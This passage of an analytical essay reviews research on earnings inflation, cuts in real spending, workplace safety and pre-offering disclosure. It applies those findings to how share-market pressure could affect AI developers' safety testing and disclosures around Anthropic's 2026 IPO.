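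Lyandres, Sun and Zhang (2005) showed how much can depend on that estimate. Companies that invest heavily tend to earn lower returns whether or not they sell shares, and issuers invest more than other companies. Adjusting for this reduced the shortfall after seasoned offerings by 37 to 46% and made it largely statistically insignificant. They did not compare aggressive issuers with conservative ones, but inventory is also an investment, so the aggressive group may have consisted partly of heavier investors.

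Eight years after Shivakumar's paper on seasoned offerings, he and Ball suggested that the bias they saw in IPO studies probably affects a wide range of research on large transactions. That casts some doubt on his earlier finding that issuers inflate earnings. Accruals reported before an offering cannot reflect inventory bought with the proceeds, but they may still reflect a fast-growing issuer stocking up in advance.

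### What survives the dispute

Most companies probably do not inflate the accounts in their prospectuses by much. Ball and Shivakumar, Ertimur and colleagues, and Jang and Park reached this conclusion by different methods, and the strongest contrary evidence comes from accounts that include months after the IPO. Even in that evidence, inflation is far from universal. In one of the early IPO studies, as Ahmad-Zaluki and colleagues point out, 62% of the companies had positive abnormal accruals, compared with the roughly half that random error alone would produce.

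The best evidence of deliberate inflation comes from the months before early investors can sell, at companies that few analysts follow. The simple model in the previous section predicts inflation there, because the weight on the share price is high and the chance of discovery is low. For seasoned offerings, the evidence of inflation is fairly good, but the evidence that it misleads investors is weaker.

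Economic pressure may also lead companies to inflate earnings. Ahmad-Zaluki and colleagues studied 254 Malaysian IPOs from 1990 to 2000 and found this mainly during the East Asian financial crisis. Aggressive accruals were associated with worse later returns only among companies that listed during the crisis.

All these studies concern accounting estimates. They would largely miss a company that raised its earnings by cutting research or maintenance, since those cuts save real cash.

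### Safety judgments without a cash flow

An optimistic accrual comes to light because earnings and cash must eventually agree. A company that expected to lose 2% of its receivables and loses 5% has to deduct the difference from its earnings. No similar process forces a developer to correct a safety report. Suppose a developer concludes that its safeguards make it very unlikely that a novice could use its model to build a biological weapon. If nobody tries, the conclusion looks equally good whether the testing was careful or careless. If somebody does try, investigators may never learn which model helped. By then the developer may also have replaced the model, and its next report will describe the new one.

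Some safety claims can be checked, much as receivables can. When a developer states that a filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests, outsiders with access to the model can send it such requests and count how many get through. We should expect less distortion in these claims than in judgments about rare disasters.

For part of the 1990s, Malaysia required many companies going public to guarantee their profits. The founders had to deliver at least 90% of the forecast profit for three years and back this commitment with a deposit of shares or a bank guarantee. Ahmad-Zaluki and colleagues found that the rule seemed to reduce the inflation of earnings, even though it could have given founders a reason to inflate them. Regulators withdrew it in 1999 because so many companies had failed to comply. An AI developer could make a comparable commitment by predicting how often its safeguards will fail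 and letting an outside body measure the failures after release, though it could not do this for a catastrophe that has never happened.

The reassuring results about prospectuses carry over poorly to safety claims. Ball and Shivakumar credit those results to auditors, litigants and others who watch a listed company's accounts, few of whom check safety tests. A developer can have dozens of analysts studying its revenue while hardly anyone outside the company can see its test records. When it makes safety claims, the developer may be more like the companies in Ertimur and colleagues' sample that few analysts follow.

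But the long argument over accruals is also a reason to be cautious about accusing developers of manipulation. Many researchers mistook inventory purchases for manipulation even though they had audited figures for thousands of companies. A developer's risk estimates might likewise fall just after an IPO because it spent some of the proceeds on better safeguards. The Jones model calculates normal accruals from a group of similar companies, but no such group exists for calculating a normal safety result. Comparing a developer with itself, as Ertimur and colleagues did, would be more promising. This could show whether its judgments become more favourable shortly before insiders can sell and whether it later withdraws them. With only a handful of developers and a few major reports from each, even a clear pattern could be chance.

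## Cuts in real spending and their effect on safety

A company can raise this year's pre-tax earnings by $10 million by spending $10 million less on research. US accounting rules generally require companies to deduct research costs in the year they incur them, so the full saving counts toward this year's earnings, while any products lost as a result might have been years away. Cuts in maintenance, training and advertising work the same way.

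In a 2005 survey that Cohen and Zarowin (2008) quote in *Accrual-Based and Real Earnings Management Activities around Seasoned Equity Offerings*, 80% of executives said they would cut research, advertising or maintenance to reach an earnings target. More than half said they would delay a new project even if this slightly reduced the company's value. Such cuts appeal to managers partly because auditors and regulators are more likely to question an accrual than a decision to spend less. But managers must cut spending before the year ends, whereas they can still revise an accrual, such as an estimate of bad debts, afterwards.

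### How researchers detect the cuts

Researchers look for spending cuts much as they look for discretionary accruals, by estimating what a company would normally spend. Cohen and Zarowin used a model that Sugata Roychowdhury published in 2006. For each industry and year, they fitted the equation

D/A = a/A + b(S/A) + e.

D is the company's discretionary spending, which covers research, advertising, and selling and administrative costs. A is again opening assets, and S is the previous year's sales. If b is 0.25 and we ignore a, a company with opening assets of 100 and sales of 80 last year would be expected to spend about 20. If it spends 16, its abnormal spending is −4% of assets. The equation uses last year's sales because managers who push up this year's sales would otherwise seem to have cut spending even if they had not.

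Managers can also raise earnings by offering discounts to bring sales forward, or by making more goods than they can sell. Suppose a factory has fixed costs of $10 million and sells a million units. If it makes a million, all $10 million counts against this year's earnings. If it makes 1.25 million, each unit carries $8 of fixed cost instead of $10, so only $8 million counts this year and the other $2 million stays in inventory. Researchers look for this in abnormally high production costs, which they measure as the cost of goods sold plus the increase in inventory.

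All these measures are residuals, like discretionary accruals, so a company that found a cheaper way to advertise would look the same as one that had dismissed its safety trainers.

### Spending around later offerings

Cohen and Zarowin (2010) concluded that companies making seasoned offerings manage real activities, and that this harms their later performance more than inflated accruals do. The study's 2008 working paper covers 1,511 US offerings between 1987 and 2006. In the year of the offering, the median company's production costs exceeded the normal level by 4.3% of assets, while in the three years on either side they were slightly below normal. But a company that spends its offering money on inventory would show the same pattern, so the objection critics raised against the accrual studies applies here too.

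The evidence of spending cuts is weaker. The median company's discretionary spending was below normal by 0.4% of assets in the offering year, or about $0.5 million for a company with the sample's median assets of $119 million. The shortfall had been just as large two years earlier and twice as large three years earlier, so it is hard to attribute to the offering.

Cohen and Zarowin also compared offerings before and after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which made accounting manipulation riskier for executives and auditors. The table shows abnormal amounts in the offering year, as percentages of assets.

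| | 1998–2001 | 2003–2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Discretionary accruals | 4.7 | 1.3 |
| Production costs | −3.2 | 2.1 |
| Discretionary spending | −0.8 | −1.3 |

Accruals fell by almost three-quarters and production costs rose. Cohen and Zarowin interpret this as a switch from accounting methods to real ones. Discretionary spending fell further below normal, but the change was not statistically significant. The earlier period also included the peak of the dot-com boom, so the law may not be the only cause of the differences.

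Among companies that sold shares, those with a large auditing firm were about seven percentage points more likely to rely heavily on real methods, and those in industries where shareholders often sue were about six points more likely. Cohen and Zarowin's list of such industries includes computer services (industry codes 7371 to 7379), and Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives its code as 7372. Close scrutiny of Anthropic's accounts makes large accounting distortions unlikely, but it could make changing operations more tempting instead.

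Investors may find real cuts harder to recognise than accruals. Kothari, Mizik and Roychowdhury (2016), in *Managing for the Moment*, found that shares did poorly after a seasoned offering most consistently when managers had raised earnings through real activities, particularly by cutting research and overheads. They concluded that these less visible methods are more likely to leave companies overvalued. However, an earlier study by Katherine Gunny, described by Cohen and Zarowin, found that investors mostly recognise what real earnings management means for future profits. Gunny did not focus on share offerings, so investors who see through such cuts in ordinary years might still miss them at an offering, when managers have more reason to present them as efficiency.

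### Injuries at companies that just meet forecasts

Some of the spending that managers can cut protects people. In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) compared injury rates at companies under different degrees of pressure from the stock market. They matched injury reports from 2002 to 2011 to 868 listed companies, yielding more than 35,000 annual records from individual workplaces such as factories and warehouses. Stock market pressure can be intense, and eBay's shares once fell 22% after its earnings missed analysts' forecasts by one cent a share (Caskey and Ozel, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix*, CLS Blue Sky Blog).

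Researchers suspected that many companies that met earnings forecasts exactly, or beat them by no more than two cents a share, had strained to do so. The median workplace at these companies reported 4.24 injuries a year per 100 employees, compared with 3.69 at all other companies, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. After adjustment for other differences, the injury rate was still 5 to 15% higher at the companies that met or narrowly beat forecasts.

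Companies that beat the forecast comfortably had fewer injuries than the companies under pressure, even though they should have been at least as busy. This suggests that the difference was not simply due to a busy year, which could raise both earnings and injuries without any cut in safety. At the companies under pressure, injuries also rose with each worker's output and with unusual cuts in discretionary spending. Caskey and Ozel could not observe safety spending directly because companies do not report it separately.

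Among companies under pressure, injury rates were lower where injuries cost the employer more. They were more than 6% lower where unions were strong and about 5% lower in states with expensive workers' compensation insurance. They were also lower at companies that relied on government contracts, which they can lose over a poor safety record.

The UCLA article describes similar findings about other harms. One study found that US companies released 15% more toxic material when they were close to their earnings forecast than when they missed or beat it by a wide margin. Another found 10% more injuries at companies that had been targeted by short sellers, who profit when a share price falls.

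Injury rates fell in the two years after private equity funds bought listed companies and took them off the stock market. Managers no longer had quarterly forecasts to meet, and the funds, which planned to resell the companies, wanted a clean safety record to show buyers. An approaching sale can therefore improve safety, at least where buyers can check the record.

### Coal mines with listed owners

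Gilje and Wittry (2021), in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, studied what happens to a workplace when its owner becomes a listed company. They followed 4,257 US coal mines, some of which changed hands between private and listed companies or had owners that went public. Comparing each mine with itself over time removes the effect of lasting differences in geology and coal type. Federal inspectors must visit every underground mine at least four times a year and every surface mine at least twice, whoever owns it. Inspectors grade each safety violation by how likely it is to cause an accident.

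Under listed ownership, violations that inspectors judged unlikely to cause an accident rose by 57%. Violations judged more likely to cause one did not increase significantly, and neither did the total once Gilje and Wittry had adjusted for output, hours worked and other differences. The increase was largest for violations that could have the most severe consequences if an accident did happen.

Deaths rose by about 0.1 per mine per year, compared with a sample average of 0.022. When Gilje and Wittry left out accidents that killed more than one miner, the increase was still 0.06, so a few disasters do not explain the result. But only 68 of the 1,411 owners were ever listed and deaths were rare, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

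The mines also produced 13% more coal per hour of work. The extra violations occurred mostly in the mines with the largest long-term productivity gains and in years when coal prices fell. Shareholders cannot easily tell bad luck from bad management in such years, so managers have more reason to push for extra production. When the regulator's reorganisations left some mines much farther from an inspection office, violations increased at those with listed owners but not at privately owned ones.

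In a rough calculation, Gilje and Wittry valued the average mine's extra coal at $3.19 million a year. The average fatal accident at a listed company reduced the value of its shares by $31.6 million, so 0.097 additional deaths a year cost shareholders about $3.06 million. The calculation overstates the benefit because it counts the coal's full sale price as profit. Still, the figures suggest that owners increased risk until doing so was no longer profitable. The calculation leaves out most of what the dead miners and their families lost.

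These figures come from the 2021 version of the paper. In a 2022 revision, Gilje and Wittry still conclude that safety deteriorates under listed owners, but no longer say it does so "dramatically".

Chen and Wittry (2026), in *Production and Externalities*, returned to the coal industry with a theory of why this happens. When a company's ownership is spread among many shareholders, none of them has much reason to supervise its managers closely, so the owners rely more on production bonuses, which also encourage managers to neglect safety. When mines moved from private to listed ownership, production rose by 11% and total violations by 33%. The increases were smaller where unions, independent directors or safety enforcement were strong.

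To test the theory, Chen and Wittry used rules that forced two large investors, California's public pension fund and Norway's sovereign wealth fund, to sell their shares in companies that mined coal for power stations. Both funds had actively supervised managers. After they sold, production, violations and the earnings targets for managers' bonuses all rose at those companies, but not at companies that mined coal for steelmaking. This supports the theory but does not independently confirm the earlier study, because Wittry worked on both studies and they use much of the same data.

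### Fewer injuries at listed companies

*Does Sunlight Kill Germs?* (Liang, Qi and colleagues, 2023) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. Across many industries, it found lower injury rates at listed companies than at private ones. Its online appendix gives averages of 8.4 injuries a year per 100 full-time workers at listed companies and 9.1 at private ones. The difference grew to about 1.8 when the same workplace was compared under listed and private ownership. Its exact size is doubtful, because one method of correcting for companies' choice of whether to list put it at 5.7, more than half the private average.

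Liang and colleagues credit the media and regulators. Journalists wrote more about safety problems at listed companies than at private ones, and when local newspapers closed, injuries rose more at listed companies. Regulators made more unscheduled inspections of listed companies and imposed larger fines.

| | Gilje and Wittry | Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | Coal mining | Many industries |
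| Comparison | Same mine under private and listed owners | Listed and private companies, and the same workplace under each |
| Outcome | Deaths, and violations that inspectors found | Injuries that employers reported |
| Effect of listing | Low-probability violations up 57%, deaths up | About 1.8 fewer injuries per 100 workers |
| Scrutiny | Frequent inspections for all mines | More press attention, inspections and fines for listed companies |

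Both findings can be right. Most injuries in the second study were nonfatal, and when a company has hundreds of them a year, the company, its insurer and its workers can quickly see whether its precautions work. Deaths are so rare that they barely affect the injury totals, and a company could reduce ordinary injuries while taking a greater risk of a fatal accident. In the coal mines, the rate of ordinary injuries did not differ significantly between listed and private owners, even though deaths increased.

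Going public also adds less scrutiny in coal mining, where inspectors already visit every mine several times a year. Inspections are infrequent in other industries, so press attention can make more difference there.

This explanation is incomplete. Managers know that a fatal mine accident will bring reporters and investigators. But a missed precaution that makes an accident slightly more likely usually has no consequences, and managers may expect none while they are in charge.

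Listed companies may also report minor injuries less fully than private ones, which would make them look safer than they are. Underreporting is less likely to have distorted Gilje and Wittry's results, because inspectors recorded the violations and deaths are hard to hide.

The result for listed companies does not contradict Caskey and Ozel, who compared listed companies with each other. A listed company may be safer on average than a private competitor and still cut corners on safety when it is about to miss a forecast.

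### Analysts as a source of pressure and scrutiny

Analysts set the forecasts that managers strain to meet, but they also seem to help prevent injuries. Bradley, Mao and Zhang (2018), in *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, used the same government injury reports as Caskey and Ozel. An increase in the number of analysts covering a company, from the 25th percentile to the 75th, lowered its injury rate by 16% of the average rate, even after they adjusted for companies' attempts to meet forecasts.

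The published version of Bradley and colleagues' *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found lower injury rates at companies with more analysts, particularly where unions or internal controls were weak. Safer companies might attract more analysts, so the researchers also looked at companies that lost analysts because brokerage firms had closed or merged, which had nothing to do with safety at those companies. Injury rates afterwards were 33% higher than at similar companies. That effect is surprisingly large, since companies usually lose only one or two analysts this way.

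Companies followed by more analysts were more likely to discuss safety on their earnings calls and to link executives' pay to it. Analysts have a financial reason to care, because companies with higher injury rates are worth less. They can see injury rates and ask about them, but they have much less information when a company lets the chance of a rare disaster rise.

### Safeguards that outsiders cannot see

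Together, these studies suggest that listing will improve an AI developer's protection against frequent, visible failures and weaken its protection against rare, severe ones. If a chatbot insults customers, thousands of people will notice within hours and the press will report it, so the developer has a strong reason to fix the problem. But if the developer spends three days instead of three weeks testing whether a model would help somebody make a pathogen, outsiders cannot tell, and the shorter test will probably have no visible consequences.

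Safety researchers' salaries probably cost a fast-growing AI developer less than either delayed launches or the computing power that safety work diverts from training models and serving customers.

Suppose three more weeks of testing would delay a launch and cost the developer $300 million in profit, but would reduce the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. A catastrophe would cost the company $50 billion and everyone else $500 billion. The tests are therefore worth $550 million to society as a whole but only $50 million to the company, so its shareholders are better off if it skips them. There is only a one in a thousand chance that skipping them will cause a catastrophe.

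Findings from the coal industry suggest that, if AI developers resemble mine owners, the pressure on safeguards should increase when growth disappoints and managers need to reassure investors. It should also increase as ownership spreads and nobody supervises the managers closely. Anthropic differs from a typical newly listed company because, according to Mowshowitz, a special class of share will let its founders largely run it indefinitely. That makes it easier for them to accept a costly delay, but doesn't require them to.

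A shortage of cash may also lead to cuts. The UCLA article mentions a 2016 study in which companies with weak cash flow or rising debt had more injuries. This seems a minor concern at Anthropic for now, since Mowshowitz puts its cash flow in the first half of 2026 at $3.9 billion, although its computing commitments could change that.

None of these studies covers an AI developer, so they do not show whether any developer has shortened its tests, reduced its safety staff or given safety researchers less computing power because it was preparing to sell shares. Mowshowitz's reading of the Anthropic prospectus is indirect evidence. He thinks the company played down both the danger of its technology and its willingness to "pay real costs for safety". A company might write this way because it intends to spend less on safety, or because it wants to reassure investors while spending as much as before,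 and the wording alone does not show which.

Mowshowitz also concludes from the filing that Anthropic will accept evaluators embedded in the company, but will take other steps to pace AI development only if the rest of the industry does too. The coal studies suggest that such evaluators could matter more after a listing, since only the mines with listed owners became less safe when inspectors moved farther away. To detect cuts, the evaluators would need to see how many days the company spent testing each model, how many people worked on safety and how much computing power they had. They would also need the same figures from before the company began preparing its offering, because cuts made during that period would otherwise look normal.

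## Promotion, silence and timing before an offering

A company preparing to sell shares can also try to raise their price by changing what it tells investors. It can issue more press releases, describe ordinary news more favorably, or hold back bad news until the sale is over. None of this changes its accounts or operations, so the tests for inflated accruals and abnormal spending would not detect it. Researchers have instead studied what companies announced before their offerings and what happened to the share price afterwards.

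### Informing investors or hyping the shares

Lang and Lundholm (2000), in *Voluntary Disclosure and Equity Offerings*, found that companies sharply increased their disclosure starting six months before a seasoned offering. The increase was greatest in the kinds of disclosure that managers have the most discretion over. It remained after adjustment for current and future earnings, so better results alone don't explain it. It also tended to be largest when existing shareholders were selling alongside the company.

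Extra disclosure before an offering could be innocent. A company's share price usually falls when it announces an offering, because investors know that managers have a reason to sell when the shares are overpriced. A company that discloses fully beforehand gives investors less reason to suspect this, and may get a better price without misleading anyone.

To separate the two explanations, Lang and Lundholm looked at whether the price gains lasted. Suppose a company's shares trade at $90 but are worth $100. If its announcements convince investors of this, the price rises to $100, barely moves when the company announces the offering, and stays there. If the shares are worth only $90, hype may still lift them to $100, but the price should drop once investors learn why the company had been making more announcements, and then drift back to $90.

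| Share price compared with similar companies | Steady disclosure | Sharply increased disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Before the offering | Rose | Rose |
| At the announcement | Fell slightly | Fell much more |
| Afterwards | Nothing unusual | Kept falling |

The results for companies that increased their disclosure were consistent with hype. Their share prices fell when they announced the offering, but by less than they had risen earlier, so these companies probably sold their shares for more than they were worth. However, the sample included only 41 small industrial companies in 1992.

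### The quiet period and the 2005 reform

One kind of disclosure did not increase. Companies made no more forward-looking statements than usual before their offerings, probably because US law discouraged them.

The Securities Act of 1933 forbids a company from offering shares before it has filed a registration statement. Lawyers call a violation "gun-jumping". The SEC has long interpreted "offer" to include anything that might help in "conditioning the public mind or arousing public interest" in the company, whatever the company intended. The statute does not define the resulting quiet period, but lawyers generally take it to run from when a company first contemplates an offering until the sale is complete.

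The SEC let companies keep publishing routine facts about their business but discouraged forecasts and anything out of the ordinary. *Voluntary Disclosure and Information Asymmetry* (Shroff, Sun and colleagues, 2013) cites a legal text warning that even moving an advertising campaign from a trade journal to the *Wall Street Journal* could be a problem. Many companies cut back their normal announcements to be safe.

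In 2005 the SEC relaxed the rules. Large companies that have been listed for some time, called "well-known seasoned issuers", may now say what they like before an offering, subject to the laws against fraud. Other companies may speak freely until 30 days before they file, provided they do not mention the offering. During those 30 days, a listed company can keep publishing its usual factual reports and forecasts, but a company going public can continue only its usual factual communications with customers, suppliers and others it is not addressing as investors.

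The 30-day limit still makes lawyers cautious. An executive might give an interview six weeks before the filing and lose the protection because the magazine publishes it four weeks before the filing. The law firm Latham & Watkins cited this kind of risk as its reason for not changing its advice to smaller issuers.

### Testing the reform

The SEC expected freer disclosure to inform investors, while critics expected it to produce more hype. Shroff and colleagues tested these predictions with 792 seasoned offerings between 2003 and 2008. They paired each issuer with a similar company that was not selling shares, and compared the 90 days before the filing with the year on either side.

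Before the reform, issuers disclosed less than usual in those 90 days. Afterwards their disclosure returned to normal, with about 36% more forecasts and 17% more press releases than under the old rules. The additional news was disproportionately good. Companies that released more good news did not have worse returns in the 18 months after the sale, which suggests that the news was not hype.

Investors also seemed better informed. The part of dealers' trading margins that protects them against better-informed traders shrank by about 17%, and analysts' earnings forecasts became about 15% more accurate. The usual 2 to 3% price drop at the announcement shrank by about 0.7 percentage points. Well-known seasoned issuers kept making extra disclosures until they filed, while other companies stopped 30 days earlier. In each group, trading conditions stayed better only as long as the extra disclosure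 continued, which makes it more likely that the disclosure caused the improvement.

The test for hype is the weakest part of the study. Shroff and colleagues acknowledge its limited power, and many of the 18-month periods included the financial crisis, when returns were unusually erratic. Still, hype does not easily explain why investors became better informed. A companion study found hype before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 but none after it, which suggests that better mandatory reporting had made promotion easier to see through. No equivalent mandatory data supports AI developers' safety claims, so in that respect their investors may be closer to the 1992 investors in Lang and Lundholm's study.

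### Late bad news and optimistic language

Managers, on average, seem to delay bad news. S. P. Kothari, Susan Shu and Peter Wysocki reasoned in 2009 that if managers release good news at once but let bad news accumulate, the bad news should be bigger when it arrives, and share prices should react more strongly to it than to good news. They found that share prices did react this way.

Research on share buybacks links the timing of news more closely to managers' motives. A company benefits from a low price when it buys back its own shares. According to a 2008 study that Shroff and colleagues describe, managers disclosed more bad news before buybacks and more good news after them. A company selling shares has the opposite incentive because it benefits from a high price.

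There is less direct evidence that companies delay bad news until after an offering. In *Explaining Communication Choices during Equity Offerings*, Hemmings, Brennan and Merkl-Davies describe a 1991 study in which companies preferred to sell shares just after an earnings announcement, and their announcements in the preceding year were better than usual. They ask whether these companies had postponed bad news until after the sale. The companies may equally have chosen to sell shares because they had had a good year.

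In 2014, Huang, Teoh and Zhang estimated how positive the language of an earnings press release should be, given the company's results, and treated the difference from the actual language as managed tone. Hemmings and colleagues report that managed tone was particularly high around seasoned offerings, and that it may inflate a share price for as long as six months. In an experiment by other researchers, inexperienced readers judged a company more favourably when the same information was worded more optimistically.

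Hemmings and colleagues therefore criticise Lang and Lundholm for counting disclosures without paying enough attention to their wording. Share prices also rose before offerings at companies with steady disclosure, perhaps because those companies had adopted a more persuasive tone. But their shares did not fall unusually afterwards, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that hype had inflated the price.

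### Safety warnings during registration

The quiet period could discourage safety warnings as well as promotion, because a warning about a model's hacking ability may also impress investors. Good intentions are no defence under the gun-jumping rules, so a cautious lawyer might approve a routine system card but advise against an unusual warning.

In practice, the 2005 reform gives companies a lot of freedom to speak before an offering. Because Anthropic did not file publicly until 26 October, the 30-day rule allowed it to publish warnings until 26 September if it did not mention the offering. OpenAI has had even more freedom because it has still not filed publicly.

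*OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) reported that both companies had published papers calling for a global slowdown in frontier AI development in the same fortnight as they released new flagship models and filed confidentially to go public. Anthropic's paper, *When AI builds itself*, came out in the week the company submitted its draft registration statement. These warnings placed little burden on the companies, because a call for everyone to slow down does not oblige any one developer to do so. Such a call also draws attention to how fast the technology is improving.

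Jacob Coxon, who had researched how to train models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic on 7 September. He accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the dangers but were "locked in a race to get there first".

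Two senior researchers still at Anthropic publicly supported parts of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said more senior employees were more worried, and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had signed a letter calling for ways to slow automated AI development.

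So the quiet period did not silence Anthropic's researchers. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) mocked this in a list of spoof risk factors, including one about employees being free to post whatever they liked. But the episode is weaker evidence about official statements, which lawyers can review, and no evidence about employees who chose to keep quiet. The warnings also don't seem to have put investors off, since Anthropic later priced its shares above its initial range. Investors may already have known about these fears, or taken them as further evidence that the technology was powerful.

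Anthropic also had political reasons to be careful. It warned in its prospectus that its public positions on safety could provoke "political backlash" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). If it had toned down its safety warnings during those months, it would be hard to tell whether the cause was securities law, the coming share sale or political pressure.

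On 19 November, hours before the shares began trading, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, praised the company's "safety-first" culture in a speech at the Nasdaq. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, contrasted the speech with a protest outside the company's headquarters the same day, where Coxon was among more than 100 people demanding a ban on AI systems that autonomously build more powerful ones. Former employees and others familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to preserve its safety culture as it grew. The speech came too late to raise the offer price, but it might have influenced people deciding whether to buy on the first day.

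### The missing third quarter

Anthropic's October filing contained accounts only up to 30 June. The AI critic Gary Marcus objected the same day in *What Anthropic left out of their draft S-1* (2026), where he warned buyers to "beware of omissions" and quoted Sherlock Holmes on the dog that did nothing in the night. His reasoning resembles the argument that buyers should treat a seller's silence as bad news.

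According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, the results Anthropic added on 2 November showed revenue growth of about 47% over the previous quarter, down from about 144%. They also showed an operating loss of $567 million after a profit of $974 million. The company blamed the loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' charitable donations.

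The critics' best evidence, reported in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, is that the October filing already included some flattering figures as of 30 September. More than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, and a measure of how much existing customers had increased their spending stood at about 900%. Anthropic evidently had detailed revenue data for the quarter by then, and it could have published a preliminary estimate of total revenue, as companies going public often do.

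But complete accounts take longer to produce than customer counts, and the timetable was tight. *Anthropic targets pre-Thanksgiving IPO launch, despite warning of AI's 'existential risks'* (Wheatley, 2026) relayed a report on 1 October that the company hoped to start its roadshow, when it would market its shares, by the week of 9 November. The company had to file publicly 15 days before the roadshow, so by filing on 26 October it could start on 10 November. If it had waited for the full accounts on 2 November, it could not have started until 17 November, nine days before Thanksgiving.

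Anthropic could not have left out its third-quarter results permanently. Under SEC rules, a company's latest accounts must normally be less than 135 days old when its registration takes effect, and the June accounts were too old by mid-November. Investors had the third-quarter results eight days before Anthropic proposed a price range and 17 days before trading began. Any advantage from the delay was probably limited to better headlines in the first week.

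Some investors had learned of the slowdown even earlier, because Anthropic disclosed its third-quarter revenue to them before the public filing, according to The Information's *Did Anthropic Miss Its Peak IPO Moment?*. Since 2019, US rules have let any company planning an offering hold private talks with large institutions before it files. Reuters had also seen the confidential prospectus in September, including several pages on existential risks. The quiet period therefore restricts what the public hears more than what large investors do. Shroff and colleagues argue that such periods encourage some investors to seek private information. Safety researchers and officials have no comparable right to a private briefing.

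In the November amendment, Anthropic also warned that it might "imminently" reach the point defined in its safety framework at which AI dramatically accelerates progress. It may have revised its estimate during that week or only improved the wording. Either way, the registration process led Anthropic to disclose a warning that was not in the first version.

### Comparable episodes at OpenAI and SpaceX

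On 8 September, the day after Coxon announced his resignation, OpenAI briefed reporters on a mathematical breakthrough by one of its models. Nolan reported that OpenAI also told them it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model at the time. Critics of the 2005 reform had feared this kind of statement, in which a company preparing to sell shares gives good news about the future. But OpenAI also competes for customers and researchers, and it had announced technical advances long before it planned an IPO. Showing that the offering made a difference would require evidence that OpenAI made such announcements more often, or more optimistically, than its usual pace of research would explain.

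Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the SEC to delay SpaceX's IPO, citing "troubling gaps" in the company's books, according to Law360's *Warren Asks SEC To Delay SpaceX IPO Over 'Troubling' Risks*. The IPO went ahead. Her request shows concern about SpaceX's disclosures, but it does not establish that the company concealed anything.

Alphabet, as a well-known seasoned issuer, can promote its AI freely before it sells new shares. Anthropic should be able to qualify for the same status about a year after its IPO. If it then sells more shares to pay for computing power, the gun-jumping rules will hardly restrict what it says about its models before the sale.

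## How risks are worded in a prospectus

When a company writes the risk factors in its prospectus, it has a reason to sound more pessimistic than it is. If its shares fall after a data breach, investors may sue it for hiding the risk, and it can defend itself by pointing to its warning. Few investors sue over a warning that never came true, so lawyers tend to add risks and seldom remove them.

Before SpaceX listed, Elon Musk spent weeks promoting data centers in space and settlements on the Moon and Mars. In its draft filing, the company told investors that both relied on unproven technologies and might never be commercially viable, according to Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026).

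A risk warning lowers what a company raises only if investors act on it. Suppose a risk has a 1% chance of causing a lawsuit that would cost Anthropic $500 million, and a warning would halve that cost. On average, the warning would save the company $2.5 million. But if the warning had lowered the offer price by one cent, Anthropic would have received about $9.6 million less for the 956 million shares it sold. The company therefore gains from the warning only if investors largely ignore it. They are most likely to ignore warnings that every company gives, which helps to explain why prospectuses contain so many of them.

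### Standard and informative warnings

In 2010 the finance researchers Kathleen Hanley and Gerard Hoberg measured how much of a US prospectus is standard text. They predicted each company's wording from other recent IPOs and from earlier IPOs in the same industry, then counted the predictable part as standard and the rest as informative. Companies with more informative prospectuses set more accurate offer prices, so they gave up less money on the first day of trading.

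In 2012 Hanley and Hoberg found that companies can protect themselves against lawsuits by telling investors more or by selling their shares cheaply. A low offer price helps because buyers who have made money have little to sue for. Investors who paid $83 for Anthropic's shares had gained $14.17 a share by the end of the first day, so the price would have had to fall almost 15% before they lost anything. Fuller disclosure reduced every type of lawsuit in the study, while a low price reduced only lawsuits over the prospectus, which do the most damage to underwriters.

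Since 2005 most listed US companies have also had to include risk factors in their annual reports. John Campbell and four colleagues reported in 2014 that companies with greater risks wrote more about them and gave more space to the kinds of risk they faced. They also found that investors took this information into account when valuing the shares. In 2016 Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi Hu and Hai Lu measured how specific risk factors were by counting names, places, dates and amounts. They found that when risk factors were more specific, share prices reacted more strongly and analysts could better judge the company's risks.

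Pressure to disclose can make a warning less informative. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies that warned about cybersecurity used to be more likely to suffer a breach later. The link weakened after the SEC issued guidance in 2011, because companies began to give the warning whether or not they were particularly exposed.

Suppose 20 of 100 companies will suffer a breach. If 30 companies warn of the risk and 12 of them suffer a breach, a company with a warning has a 40% chance of a breach, against 11% for one without. If 95 companies warn of it and 19 of them suffer a breach, the chance is 20% with or without a warning. More companies have then disclosed the risk, but the warning no longer helps investors tell which ones are more likely to be breached.

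Warnings about AI may also be becoming generic. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 US companies. The share of companies that mentioned AI in their risk factors rose from 4% in the reports for 2020 to 43% in those for 2024. In 2024, 26% of all companies mentioned AI as a risk but not in the description of their business, while 7% did the reverse. Some of the 26% may have had good reason, since AI can threaten a company that doesn't use it. But Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also read several hundred of the sentences about AI risk and found that many were generic or gave no detail on what the company was doing about the risk.

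### Warning of something that has already happened

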